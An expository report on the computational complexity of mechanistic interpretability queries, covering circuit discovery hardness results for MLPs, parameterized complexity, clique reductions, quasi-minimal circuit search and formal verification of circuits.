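# Which structural properties of trained networks could make mechanistic interpretability tractable

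## Interpretability questions as computational problems

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the computation inside it. Engineers design the training process rather than the computation itself. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the network performs well, but it doesn't explain what those numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding: someone understands a network when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach another goal, such as editing the network or monitoring it for signs of dangerous reasoning. The usual approach is to break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. This can reveal unexpected methods.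 For example, researchers who took apart a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person would add and carry.

Some interpretability questions are precise enough to treat as mathematical problems, such as finding the smallest set of neurons that produces a given output. Results from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, are mostly discouraging here. Under standard assumptions, no fast method solves this problem for every possible network. Parameterized complexity, a refinement of the theory developed around 1990, is the study of which features of a problem could limit the computation required. For a neural network, the candidates include the number of layers, the number of connections per neuron and the size of the set of neurons being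 sought.

### Networks, circuits and ablation

The theorems mostly concern the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of network. Its neurons, also called units, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) write a whole layer as hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ), where hᵢ₋₁ is the list of values from the previous layer, Wᵢ the matrix of weights and bᵢ the list of biases. In the internal layers of their networks, f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last neuron in their networks outputs 1 when its sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise.

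MLPs are also part of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and a typical layer has two blocks. An attention block moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP block then processes each position separately.

A six-neuron network is enough to show what researchers look for. It has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1; three hidden neurons, p, q and r; and one output neuron. The hidden neurons compute p = ReLU(a + b − 1), q = ReLU(b) and r = ReLU(2a − b), and the output is on when 2p + q + r ≥ 2.

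| Input (a, b) | p | q | r | 2p + q + r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | off |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | on |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | on |

A circuit is a subset of a network's units with the connections among them. Ablating a unit means removing its influence by fixing its activation, either at zero or at its average over some set of inputs. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other units are ablated. In the example, the inputs and the output neuron always stay, so the only choice is which hidden neurons to keep.

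On the input (1, 1), the network's output is on. When ablated neurons are set to zero, neuron p alone contributes 2, which is enough to keep the output on, so {p} is a sufficient circuit. No smaller one exists, which makes it a minimum circuit. The pair {q, r} also reaches 2. It is larger than {p}, but it is still minimal, meaning that neither neuron can be removed, because each contributes only 1. The pair {p, r} is sufficient but not minimal, because r is unnecessary. Theorists call such a circuit quasi-minimal, meaning that it has at least one known unit whose removal breaks it, here p, while others may be unnecessary.

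All of this concerned a single input. On (1, 0) the full network is on and the circuit {p} is off, so {p} explains one case and fails on another. The pair {q, r} agrees with the full network on all four inputs. A question about one or a few given inputs is a local query, and a question about every possible input is a global one. (A query, here and throughout, is a precisely stated question about a network's inner workings, treated as a computational problem.)

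Whether a circuit counts as sufficient can depend on whether ablation sets activations to zero or to their averages. Over the four inputs, the averages of p, q and r are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. On the input (1, 1), keeping only q and setting p and r to zero leaves a total of 1, so the output goes off. Setting p and r to their averages instead gives 2 × 1/4 + 1 + 3/4 = 2.25, so the output stays on and q alone counts as sufficient. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, the most systematic study of these queries, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) acknowledge the standing complaint that zero is an arbitrary value, but still define sufficient circuits by outright removal. They treat replacing activations with other values as a separate query.

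Practitioners define circuits more loosely. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes them as searching for a minimal part of the network that preserves its performance on a task, as judged by some metric and threshold. The circuit they find can depend heavily on both. Theorists instead require identical output, which removes the choice of metric and threshold. This makes proofs possible, but it also means the theorems match everyday practice less closely. Adolfi and colleagues also treat single neurons as the units of a circuit, whereas single neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

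### P, NP and the level above

The example has eight possible sets of hidden neurons, few enough to test by hand. A network with 300 hidden neurons has 2^300 such sets, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to test one by one. A query about a network that large is feasible only if some method can answer it without testing every set.

A problem belongs to the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n^2 or n^3. It belongs to NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, and if they do, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

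Theorists usually phrase a query as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for a given input. Barceló and colleagues point out that, for their own queries, anyone who could find the smallest solution could also answer the yes-or-no version, so finding it is at least as hard. The local query above is in NP because one can check a candidate circuit by running it and the full network on the input and comparing the outputs.

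The global version has no such easy check, because a candidate circuit must agree with the network on every input. A network that takes 100 binary values has 2^100 possible inputs, about 10^30. Solving the problem means searching for a circuit and, for each candidate, searching for an input on which it fails. Problems of the form "is there an X such that for every Y ..." make up the class Sigma-2, which is one level above NP. They would be in NP if any NP question could be settled in a single step. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the local query is as hard as any problem in NP and the global query is as hard as any problem in Sigma-2.

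### Confining the cost to a structural parameter

NP-hardness relates running time to a single number, the total size of the input. Parameterized complexity adds a second number, k, which measures some feature of the instance. Here k is a structural parameter, a measurable feature of the network or of the requested circuit, such as depth or circuit size, used to bound the time needed to answer a query. Much of the AI literature also uses "parameters" for the numbers that a network learns, but this report always calls those "weights". The hope is that the combinatorial explosion can "be confined to certain structural parameters that are small in practical settings" (*An Algorithmic Framework for Locally Constrained Homomorphisms*, 2022).

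The best outcome is fixed-parameter tractability (FPT), where an algorithm runs in time f(k) · n^c. The function f may grow arbitrarily fast, but the exponent c is constant. A standard example from graph theory is placing k guards on the nodes of a graph so that every edge has a guard on at least one end. An algorithm can start with any unguarded edge. One of its two ends must get a guard, so the algorithm tries each in turn, and in each case moves on to another unguarded edge. The guards run out after k choices, so there are at most 2^k sequences of choices to follow. Each sequence takes time roughly proportional to the size of the graph, so the running time is exponential only in the number of guards.

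A weaker outcome is membership in XP, which requires only an algorithm that runs in time n^f(k). This running time is polynomial for each fixed k, but the exponent may grow with k. For example, testing every set of k neurons takes about n^k steps.

Both running times are polynomial in n once k is fixed, but they can differ greatly. For a network of n = 10,000 units and a circuit of size k = 5, n^k is 10^20 steps, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about 3,000 years. The FPT bound 2^k · n gives 32 × 10,000 = 320,000 steps, which the same machine would finish in about a third of a millisecond.

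An FPT result does not guarantee a usable algorithm. For n = 10,000, the bound 2^k · n exceeds 10^34 steps at k = 100 and is about 2 × 10^94 at k = 300. If 10^20 steps is the practical limit, the bound stays within it only up to k = 53. And 2^k grows slowly by the standards of the field. With f(k) = 2^(k^2), which the definition also allows, the limit drops to k = 7. Better algorithms can raise such limits (for the problem of the guards, refinements of the branching method have raised the limit on k from 53 to about 190), but a circuit with hundreds of neurons is still too large unless f grows very slowly. So even after a proof that a query is FPT in some feature, we need to find out how fast f grows and how large the feature is in networks that people actually train.

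Two levels of hardness suggest that a problem has no FPT algorithm. A problem is W[1]-hard if an FPT algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class W[1], which plays roughly the role that NP plays in ordinary complexity theory. The standard example is finding a clique, a set of k nodes in a graph that are all joined to one another. A W[1]-hard problem has no algorithm with running time f(k) · n^c unless FPT = W[1], though it may still have one with running time n^f(k). A para-NP-hard problem is harder still, because it remains NP-hard even when k is fixed at some constant. A familiar example is colouring a map-like graph so that neighbours differ, where k is the number of colours. This is already NP-hard with three colours. *Parameterized Complexity of Scheduling Problems in Robotic Process Automation* (2026) notes that such a problem lies outside even XP unless P = NP.

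These verdicts rest on conjectures. W[1]-hardness implies intractability only if FPT and W[1] differ, and one of the usual reasons for believing that they do was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted. The refutation removes that reason without showing that the two classes coincide. Para-NP-hardness needs only P ≠ NP, a weaker assumption, so verdicts based on it are somewhat more secure. Whether P ≠ NP is still an open question. On 24 November 2026, Scott Aaronson put its probability at 96 percent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). He had lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation, then raised it by a point when the two companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

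### What carries over from one result to another

A complexity bound can depend on several structural parameters at once. Adolfi and colleagues consider, among others, a network's depth, its numbers of input and output neurons, and its largest weight and bias, along with the corresponding parameters of the requested circuit. Adding a parameter to the set never makes a query harder, because an algorithm that does well when depth is small can ignore the weights and do just as well when depth and the largest weight are both small. It follows that if a query is hard for a set of parameters taken together, it is hard for every subset of them. A hardness theorem for five parameters together therefore also proves hardness for every smaller combination of them, including each one alone. The theorem does not cover parameters outside the set. A query that is hard for depth and weight size together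 might still be easy for networks with low treewidth, a measure of how close a graph is to a tree.

A parameterization can also include too much to be useful. If the structural parameter is the total number of neurons, the local circuit query is trivially fixed-parameter tractable (FPT), since one can test every subset of neurons. This result has no practical value because the number of neurons is never small.

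Hardness for MLPs is a reason to expect hardness for the transformers that contain them. If an algorithm could answer some circuit query quickly for every transformer, one could build a hard MLP into a transformer, set the attention weights to zero and use the algorithm to get the answer for the MLP. This argument needs a construction that leaves the answer to the query unchanged, which takes some care in a real architecture. Adolfi and colleagues claim only that their results transfer "to some extent" and bear on the search for circuits at the level of neurons. A fast algorithm for MLPs may not carry over to transformers, because it may rely on a property that attention destroys, so the transformer case would need a separate proof.

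### Worst cases and trained networks

Every hardness result described here is about the worst case. A typical proof starts with a problem already known to be hard, such as finding a clique in a graph, and encodes each graph in the weights of a network so that a small circuit exists exactly when the clique does. The theorem needs only one such family of networks, even if nobody would train networks like these in practice. A network trained to predict text may be much easier to analyze.

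Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that too little is known about trained networks to justify any narrower assumption. They accept that trained networks could in principle have an internal structure that makes ideal circuits easy to find, but judge that the empirical evidence so far "speaks against this". Their evidence is that existing search methods often disagree with one another, return circuits with superfluous parts, or find circuits that stop matching the network on new inputs. This is weaker support than it may seem, because a search method can fail on a network with plenty of convenient structure if it doesn't use that structure, and the common methods were not designed around any particular structural parameter.

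A trained network would be tractable in the sense of these theorems if some feature of it were small, the query were FPT in that feature with a tolerable f, and an algorithm could find and exploit the structure. Depth is the natural feature to try first because it is easy to measure and designers choose it freely, but we cannot say which feature would make a query easier until we know what makes it hard.

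## How hard it is to find a circuit

Adolfi and colleagues formalized the questions that circuit researchers ask informally as computational problems on MLPs, and worked out the complexity of each. They built on Barceló and colleagues, who had classified questions about a network's inputs by complexity, such as which few input features are enough to fix a prediction. Adolfi and colleagues kept the earlier definition of an MLP but searched over neurons instead of input features.

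### The queries

In the table, the person asking chooses the size limit u, the set H and the number k.

| Query | What it asks | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Do some u or fewer units give the network's output by themselves? | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
| Necessary circuit | Do some u or fewer units include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
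| Ablation | Does removing some u or fewer units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping | Does fixing some u or fewer units at a chosen value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | Can some u or fewer units, given their activations from another input, make the network produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Does the output survive the removal of any k or fewer units from H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
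| Counting | How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-hard | #P-hard |

A problem is complete for a class when it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. A problem is in coNP when a "no" answer has a short proof, as a "yes" answer does in NP. For robustness, that proof is a single set of removals that changes the output. #P contains the problems that ask how many solutions an NP question has, and counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any.

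The six-neuron network from the previous section shows how the queries differ. On the input (1, 1), neurons p, q and r contribute 2, 1 and 1 to the output neuron, which needs a total of at least 2 to stay on. The sufficient circuits are {p}, {q, r} and every larger set that contains either, five of the eight possible sets. A necessary circuit must share a neuron with both {p} and {q, r}, so the smallest ones are {p, q} and {p, r}. These pairs are also the smallest answers to the ablation query, because removing either pair leaves a total of 1. The two queries agree here because no hidden neuron lowers the output. In a network with negative weights, removing one more neuron can restore the original output, so the answers can differ.

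Clamping and patching are easier to see on (0, 1), where the total is 1 and the output is off. Clamping r means fixing its value, here at 1, which raises the total to 2 and turns the output on. Patching instead uses a value from a real run. The activation of p was 1 on (1, 1), and putting that value into the run on (0, 1) raises the total to 3, so the output comes on as it did for (1, 1). On (1, 1), the network is robust to losing any one hidden neuron, but losing both p and q turns the output off.

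Another easy query is to find the single neurons that respond above some threshold to every input in one set and below it to every input in another. Adolfi and colleagues call these gnostic neurons, after an old idea in neuroscience that one cell might represent one thing, such as a grandmother. Finding them takes polynomial time, because one can run the network on each input and read off the activations. Queries become harder when the answer is a set of neurons that have to work together.

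### One input or every input

A proposed circuit is easy to check on one input but hard to check on every input. The local query, which concerns a single input, is in NP, so one can translate any instance of it into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some setting of true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions. SAT solvers can often handle very large instances of this problem, even though it is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues include such translations among their constructive results. A Sigma-2 query has no polynomial-size translation unless NP and Sigma-2 are the same class. A solver could still work in rounds, proposing a circuit, searching for an input on which it fails, and then proposing another, but it may need exponentially many rounds.

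Global questions can also be easier than local ones, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) found for a related problem in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. They study sets of input features that, when held fixed, keep the prediction the same with at least a chosen probability while the other features vary at random. Their global version averages this probability over inputs, whereas Adolfi and colleagues require agreement on every input.

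A network that computes "a or b" on two random bits shows why averaging helps. On the input (0, 1) its output is 1. A random input gives the same output with probability 3/4, but this falls to 1/2 when a is fixed at 0, so adding a feature makes the local explanation worse. Averaged over all four inputs, the probability of getting the same output is 0.625 with no bit fixed, 0.75 with a fixed and 1 with both fixed. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when a feature is added. On a fixed dataset, an algorithm can therefore find in polynomial time a set from which no feature can be dropped, even for a neural network, while the local version is NP-hard. The paper also gives a constant-factor approximation to the smallest global set and shows that no bounded approximation is possible locally.

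These theorems concern input features and do not transfer directly to circuits, because removing a neuron changes the function the network computes. Still, they suggest that global circuit queries are hard partly because they require the circuit to be right on every input, which practitioners rarely require.

### Hiding a clique in a network

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the local query is NP-hard by encoding the clique problem in a network's weights. The clique problem is to determine whether a graph contains a clique, a set of k nodes that are all joined to one another. For example, a graph with nodes A, B, C and D and edges AB, AC, BC and CD contains a clique of three nodes, A, B and C.

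The network has four layers. The first is a single input neuron, which receives the value 1. The second has one neuron for each node of the graph, and each copies the input. The third has one neuron for each edge. Each edge neuron adds the values of its two nodes and subtracts 1, so the neuron for AB computes ReLU(A + B − 1) and is active only if both A and B are. The last layer is an output neuron that is active when at least three edge neurons are, because a clique of three nodes has three edges.

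This makes ten units in all. When the whole network runs, every node neuron and every edge neuron has the value 1, the output neuron receives 4, and the output is on. Now we ask for a sufficient circuit of at most eight units. The input and output neurons take up two places. Keeping the output on requires three active edge neurons, which leaves room for three node neurons. There are four ways to choose three edges:

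| Edge neurons in the circuit | Node neurons they need | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| AB, AC, BC | A, B, C | 8 |
| AB, AC, CD | A, B, C, D | 9 |
| AB, BC, CD | A, B, C, D | 9 |
| AC, BC, CD | A, B, C, D | 9 |

Only the clique fits. If we leave out D to save a unit in the second row, the neuron for CD receives 1 − 1 = 0, so the output neuron receives only 2 and turns off.

If we replace the edge BC with BD, the graph becomes a square, in which no three nodes are all joined to each other. The new network also has ten units in four layers, and its output is still on. But any three edges of the square touch all four nodes, so the smallest sufficient circuit now has nine units, and the answer to the query changes from yes to no.

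For a clique of k nodes, the output neuron requires k(k − 1)/2 active edge neurons, and the size limit leaves room for only k node neurons. The only way to fit that many edges among k nodes is to join every pair. (A graph with fewer than k(k − 1)/2 edges has no such clique, so one can answer "no" without building a network.)

Finding a circuit is hard because each neuron's value depends on which others are included. Whether A is worth including depends on which edge neurons the circuit uses, and how many more neurons an edge neuron requires depends on which node neurons are already there. We can list the possibilities for four nodes, but with 1,000 nodes and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose the ten node neurons, even though the target circuit has only 57 units. Better algorithms for finding cliques avoid some of this search, but none is known to prevent its combinatorial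 growth in general.

### The features that do not help

The same construction also proves parameterized hardness for many features of the network at once. Finding a clique of size k is W[1]-hard when k is the parameter. If a feature of the constructed network depends only on k, and not on the size of the graph, an algorithm that is FPT in that feature would also give an FPT algorithm for finding cliques.

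| Structural parameter | In the example | For a clique of k nodes (k ≥ 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the network, in layers | 4 | 4 |
| Input units | 1 | 1 |
| Output units | 1 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1 |
| Largest bias, ignoring sign | 3 | about k(k − 1)/2 |
| Size of the requested circuit | 8 | k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 |
| Depth of the requested circuit | 4 | 4 |
| Width of the requested circuit | 3 | k(k − 1)/2 |
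| Width of the network | 4 | number of nodes or edges, whichever is larger |
| Total units in the network | 10 | nodes + edges + 2 |

The features in the first eight rows are all small whenever k is small, so the local query is W[1]-hard even when all eight are small at the same time. Under the standard conjecture, the query therefore has no FPT algorithm even if the network is shallow, its weights are small, and the circuit to be found is small.

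The network's depth, number of input units, number of output units and largest weight stay constant as k grows. Finding cliques is NP-hard when k can be any number, so the circuit query is NP-hard even on networks with four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1. The query is therefore para-NP-hard with those four features as parameters, and it has no XP algorithm unless P = NP. It is easier when the parameter is u, the maximum size of the requested circuit, because testing every set of up to u units is an XP algorithm.

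The last two rows differ because a large graph produces a wide network with many units however small k is. The construction therefore proves nothing about narrow networks. Adolfi and colleagues list the network's width and its total number of units among the features they consider, but they don't prove hardness for any set that includes either. They do prove that the query is FPT in depth and width together. This follows from the trivial result for the total number of units, because depth times width is at least that number. It again amounts to searching the whole network, and it doesn't settle how hard the query is for narrow networks of arbitrary depth.

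Width also matters for computing SHAP, another kind of explanation, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input features. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that SHAP can be computed efficiently for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, when width and sparsity are both fixed. The computation remains hard even when depth is held constant.

### Settling for an approximate answer

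A user might accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest. The usual goal is a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which lets the user pick any margin, such as 10 percent or 1 percent, and finds a circuit within it in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no such scheme exists for local or global sufficient circuits.

For the local query, this also rules out a guarantee that the circuit found has at most ten more units than the smallest one. Ten extra units are a small fraction of a large circuit, and one can find a small circuit exactly by testing every set up to some fixed size. One could therefore turn an algorithm with that guarantee into an approximation scheme.

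A looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most three times the size of the smallest, is easy to achieve in the networks built from graphs. Every minimal circuit there contains exactly k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons, and each edge neuron needs at most two node neurons, so every minimal circuit is less than three times the size of the smallest. These networks therefore can't be used to rule out a threefold approximation. For ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits, however, Adolfi and colleagues rule out approximation within any constant factor.

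They also sketch a proof that covers algorithms that sometimes err, including those that fail on only a few instances. This is only weak evidence about the networks that training typically produces, because trained networks are a tiny share of all possible networks. A method could work on every trained network even if it failed on nearly all the others.

### Quasi-minimal circuits and greedy search

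Looking for a circuit that meets a weaker condition than minimality works better than trying to approximate a minimal circuit. Adolfi and colleagues show that, for given inputs, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in polynomial time. A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one known component whose removal breaks the circuit.

Binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit, meaning a sufficient circuit with at least one unit whose removal makes it insufficient. Suppose the units are removed one by one, in any order. The circuit starts as the whole network, which is sufficient, and ends with no removable units left, when we assume the output is wrong. At least one removal must therefore turn a sufficient circuit into an insufficient one. The search tests the circuit halfway through the removals. If it is sufficient, such a removal must lie in the second half, and if it isn't, one must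 lie in the first half. The search repeats this on the chosen half until a single removal remains, and the circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal. For a network of a million units, this takes about 20 tests.

The result depends on the order in which units are removed. In the six-neuron network on (1, 1), suppose we remove r, then p, then q. The output stays on without r but goes off once p is also removed, so the search returns {p, q}, with p as the known breaking point, even though q is superfluous. If we remove r, then q, then p, the search returns {p}, which is the minimum. The guarantee puts no useful limit on size, because the whole network is a valid answer if the first unit in the order is indispensable.

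The method also needs a sufficiency test that takes little compute. Such a test exists for the local query but not for the global one, so the algorithm doesn't carry over to circuits that must work on every input.

Greedy search has a similar weakness. ACDC, an automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backwards from a network's output and removes each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Adolfi and colleagues explain its results with their notion of quasi-minimality, which guarantees only that the circuit contains a breaking point, a part whose removal makes the circuit fail. ACDC doesn't recheck parts it kept earlier, although later removals may have made them unnecessary.

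Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this more exact by distinguishing four grades of minimality. They illustrate these grades with a toy network that combines the outputs of six components by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component outputs the second input bit, x₂, two output the first bit, x₁, two output x₁ XOR x₂, and one always outputs 0. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so the network as a whole outputs x₂.

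Keeping the first five components gives a quasi-minimal circuit, because removing the x₂ component breaks it. The x₂ component and the two copies of x₁ form a locally minimal circuit, because removing any one of the three breaks it. Removing both copies of x₁ doesn't break it, however, because they cancel. Removing any group of components from a subset-minimal circuit breaks it. One example is a copy of x₁ with a copy of x₁ XOR x₂, which produce x₂ together but not separately. The smallest circuit is the x₂ component by itself, which Hadad and colleagues call cardinally minimal.

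Finding a circuit that meets a stricter standard of minimality takes more tests. In a network of n parts, binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n tests, and a single greedy pass finds one within n. Repeating the pass until no more parts can be removed yields a locally minimal circuit in at most about n² tests. For 1,000 parts, binary search takes roughly ten tests, a single pass up to a thousand, and repeated passes up to about a million.

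Greedy search does much better when adding units to a sufficient circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity. A unit that the search could not remove earlier then remains necessary later, so one pass ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Finding the smallest circuit is still NP-hard, even for the networks built from graphs, which are monotone because all their weights are zero or positive. In the four-node example, a greedy search that removes the neuron for AB first has to keep those for AC, BC and CD. It ends with nine units, none of which it can remove, although a circuit of eight exists.

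### Testing robustness

The robustness query becomes tractable for a simpler reason. To check whether removing up to k units from a set H changes the output on a given input, one can try removing every subset of up to k units. There are at most 2^|H| such subsets, where |H| is the number of units in H, and each takes one run of the network, so the query is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in |H|. A set of 20 units takes up to about a million runs, which is practical for a small network, but a set of 60 takes up to about 10^18.

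Here the investigator chooses the structural parameter. Someone who suspects that 15 neurons back one another up can test this exactly, however large the rest of the network is. The result covers only those 15 neurons, and choosing them well is a separate problem.

The main text of Adolfi and colleagues' paper classifies the global query, which covers every input, as FPT in |H| too, but the appendix proves this only when the number of input units is a second parameter. The proof needs this parameter because each subset of H must be tested on every input, and a network with m binary input units has 2^m possible inputs. With 20 units in H and 100 input units, this would take about 10^36 runs.

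### Whether trained networks are worst cases

Nobody trains a network to encode a clique problem, so trained networks may still be easier to analyse than the theorems suggest. Adolfi and colleagues argue against this hope partly on the grounds that existing search methods return circuits with superfluous parts. Their own account of greedy search weakens that evidence, because a search that guarantees only quasi-minimality can leave superfluous parts even in a network that is easy to analyse. In the XOR example, anyone can find the minimum by hand, but a greedy search removes only the component that always outputs 0, because removing any other single component changes the output. It ends with five components when one would be enough. The superfluous parts do suggest that trained networks are not monotonic in the sense above, or that the thresholds are loose, but they don't rule out other structure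 that could make circuits easier to find.

Experiments with formal verification partly address the difficulty of finding circuits. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's behaviour over a whole region of inputs, a problem that is NP-hard in the worst case for ReLU networks. Hadad and colleagues connect a copy of the candidate circuit and the full network to the same input layer, then use a verifier called α-β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs. If the bound is small enough, the circuit matches the network at every point in the region, not only at sampled points. A similar setup lets the ablated units take any values they could reach for inputs in the region, which avoids having to choose between setting them to zero and setting them to their average.

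They ran this on vision models that are standard in verification research and obtained certified circuits. Circuits found by sampling did much worse, and extremely small changes to the input could break their agreement with the full network. So a query that is hard in general was manageable on these trained networks. But the regions were small neighbourhoods of given images, which lie between a local and a global query, and the circuits only had to match the network's output within a tolerance, while the theorems require identical output. Certifying a circuit also doesn't show that it is the smallest. The experiments are evidence against using worst-case hardness to predict difficulty in practice, but they don't show that minimum circuits are easy to find in trained networks.

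*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) is relevant only by analogy. It analyzes when one can remove an input, such as a sensor, from a fixed decision system without changing any decision. Even checking a single removal is coNP-complete when a compact circuit describes the system. In one respect this problem is easier than finding a circuit inside a network, because if every combination of input values can occur, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs to keep, whereas the six-neuron network has two separate minimal circuits on (1, 1).

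The most relevant experiment uses a digit classifier that reads sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but preserving every prediction over all 4^16 combinations, about 4.3 billion, took fifteen. Simas could establish the second number without checking every combination because the classifier was known in advance to be a decision tree. Its leaves divide the inputs into boxes with one prediction each, so it was enough to compare the boxes.

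A circuit search in a trained network has no such description to start from. Researchers first have to find helpful structure that the networks built from graphs lack. Those networks have four layers, a single input and no weight above 1, so shallowness or few inputs alone cannot make a circuit easy to find.

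## Depth and input dimension

The clique network has two hidden layers, one for nodes and one for edges. With a single hidden layer, the local circuit query can be easy. If the inputs always stay in the circuit and there is one output neuron, each hidden neuron adds a fixed amount to the output neuron's total on the given input, so taking the neurons with the largest contributions first can keep the output on. In the six-neuron network on (1, 1), this picks p, which is enough by itself. The method fails with a second hidden layer because a second-layer neuron's contribution depends on which first-layer neurons remain.

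Other queries are hard even with one hidden layer. One is finding the smallest sufficient reason, where a sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values determine the output whatever the other features are. The six-neuron network is on exactly when a = 1, so on input (1, 1) the feature a alone is a sufficient reason. For a network with no hidden layer, Barceló and colleagues find the smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time by ranking the features by how strongly each pushes the output towards its current value. They prove that the query is Sigma-2-complete for MLPs, and their proof needs only a small, fixed number of layers. Adolfi and colleagues show that one hidden layer is enough to make the query NP-hard and W[1]-hard. The W[1]-hardness holds even when depth, the number of output units, the largest weight and the largest bias are all parameters together.

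That list leaves out the number of input features, and the query is feasible when there are few binary features. In each test, a feature is either fixed at its given value, free and set to 0, or free and set to 1. Testing every combination therefore takes at most 3^m runs for m features, or about 3.5 billion for m = 20.

Reducing depth can still make a hard query easier. Barceló and colleagues study the query of finding the smallest number of input bits to flip to change the output. For networks whose weights have few digits, they prove that this query is strictly easier with 6 layers than with 36, assuming that a hierarchy of parameterized complexity classes related to W[1] does not collapse. Even with 6 layers, though, the query is hard for the lowest class in that hierarchy.

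### Hiding a clique in the input

A network that takes even one real number as input has infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can test them all. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) studies whether questions about a network's behavior over all inputs are feasible to answer when the input dimension, d, is small. Its central question, positivity, is whether any input makes the network's output greater than zero. A safety engineer might ask this about a network that outputs how far some quantity exceeds its limit.

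Positivity is W[1]-hard in d even with only one hidden layer. The proof again reduces from a clique problem, but the clique now corresponds to a choice of input values instead of neurons. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find a clique with one node of each colour. This problem is also W[1]-hard. The network has one input per colour, and setting an input to a node's code number selects that node.

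The graph from the previous section has edges AB, AC, BC and CD. Let A be red, B and D blue, and C green, and let the codes of A, B, C and D be 1, 2, 4 and 8. For each node, three hidden neurons together produce a narrow spike, which rises from 0 to 1 at the node's code and falls back to 0. For each edge, three more neurons produce a spike where two inputs add up to the sum of its endpoints' codes. No two pairs of codes have the same sum, so the sum identifies the pair. The output neuron adds the spikes and subtracts 5.

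| Input (red, blue, green) | Nodes selected | Node spikes | Edge spikes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 4) | A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 8, 4) | A, D, C | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The second input fails because the graph has no edge AD. In general, the output can exceed zero only if the graph has a clique with one node of each colour. A larger graph adds hidden neurons but no inputs, so d depends only on k. (Each hidden neuron reads only one or two inputs, so sparse weights do not remove the difficulty.)

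With h hidden layers, positivity is W[h]-hard in d. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on are presumed to contain increasingly hard problems, and extra layers let a network represent the more complicated logical formulas that define the higher classes. Froese and colleagues state this as W[ℓ − 1]-hardness for ℓ layers because they also count the output layer.

Their results also affect the search for global circuits, where one may want to check whether a candidate circuit's real-valued output equals the full network's on every real-valued input. With one hidden layer, the difference between the two outputs is the sum of the ablated neurons' contributions. A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether this sum is zero everywhere, because each neuron bends the function along the boundary where it switches on, and only neurons with the same boundary can cancel each other's bends. With two hidden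 layers, no algorithm for this check is FPT in d unless FPT = W[1]. The network can contain a part that outputs zero everywhere unless some graph has a clique of a given size, and the candidate circuit can be the rest of the network.

### The cost of checking every region

A brute-force search over linear regions can still decide positivity. A ReLU network divides its input space into these regions, and within each one every neuron is either always on or always off. The output there is a linear function of the input, so linear programming can find its maximum in polynomial time. A hidden layer of n neurons divides d-dimensional space into at most about n^d regions, and each further layer can divide each of those into at most about n^d, so h hidden layers produce at most about n^(hd) regions. This bound puts positivity in XP when parameterized by h and d together. The table gives the bound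 for layers of 100 neurons.

| Inputs (d) | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 10^8 | 10^12 |
| 5 | 10^10 | 10^20 | 10^30 |
| 20 | 10^40 | 10^80 | 10^120 |

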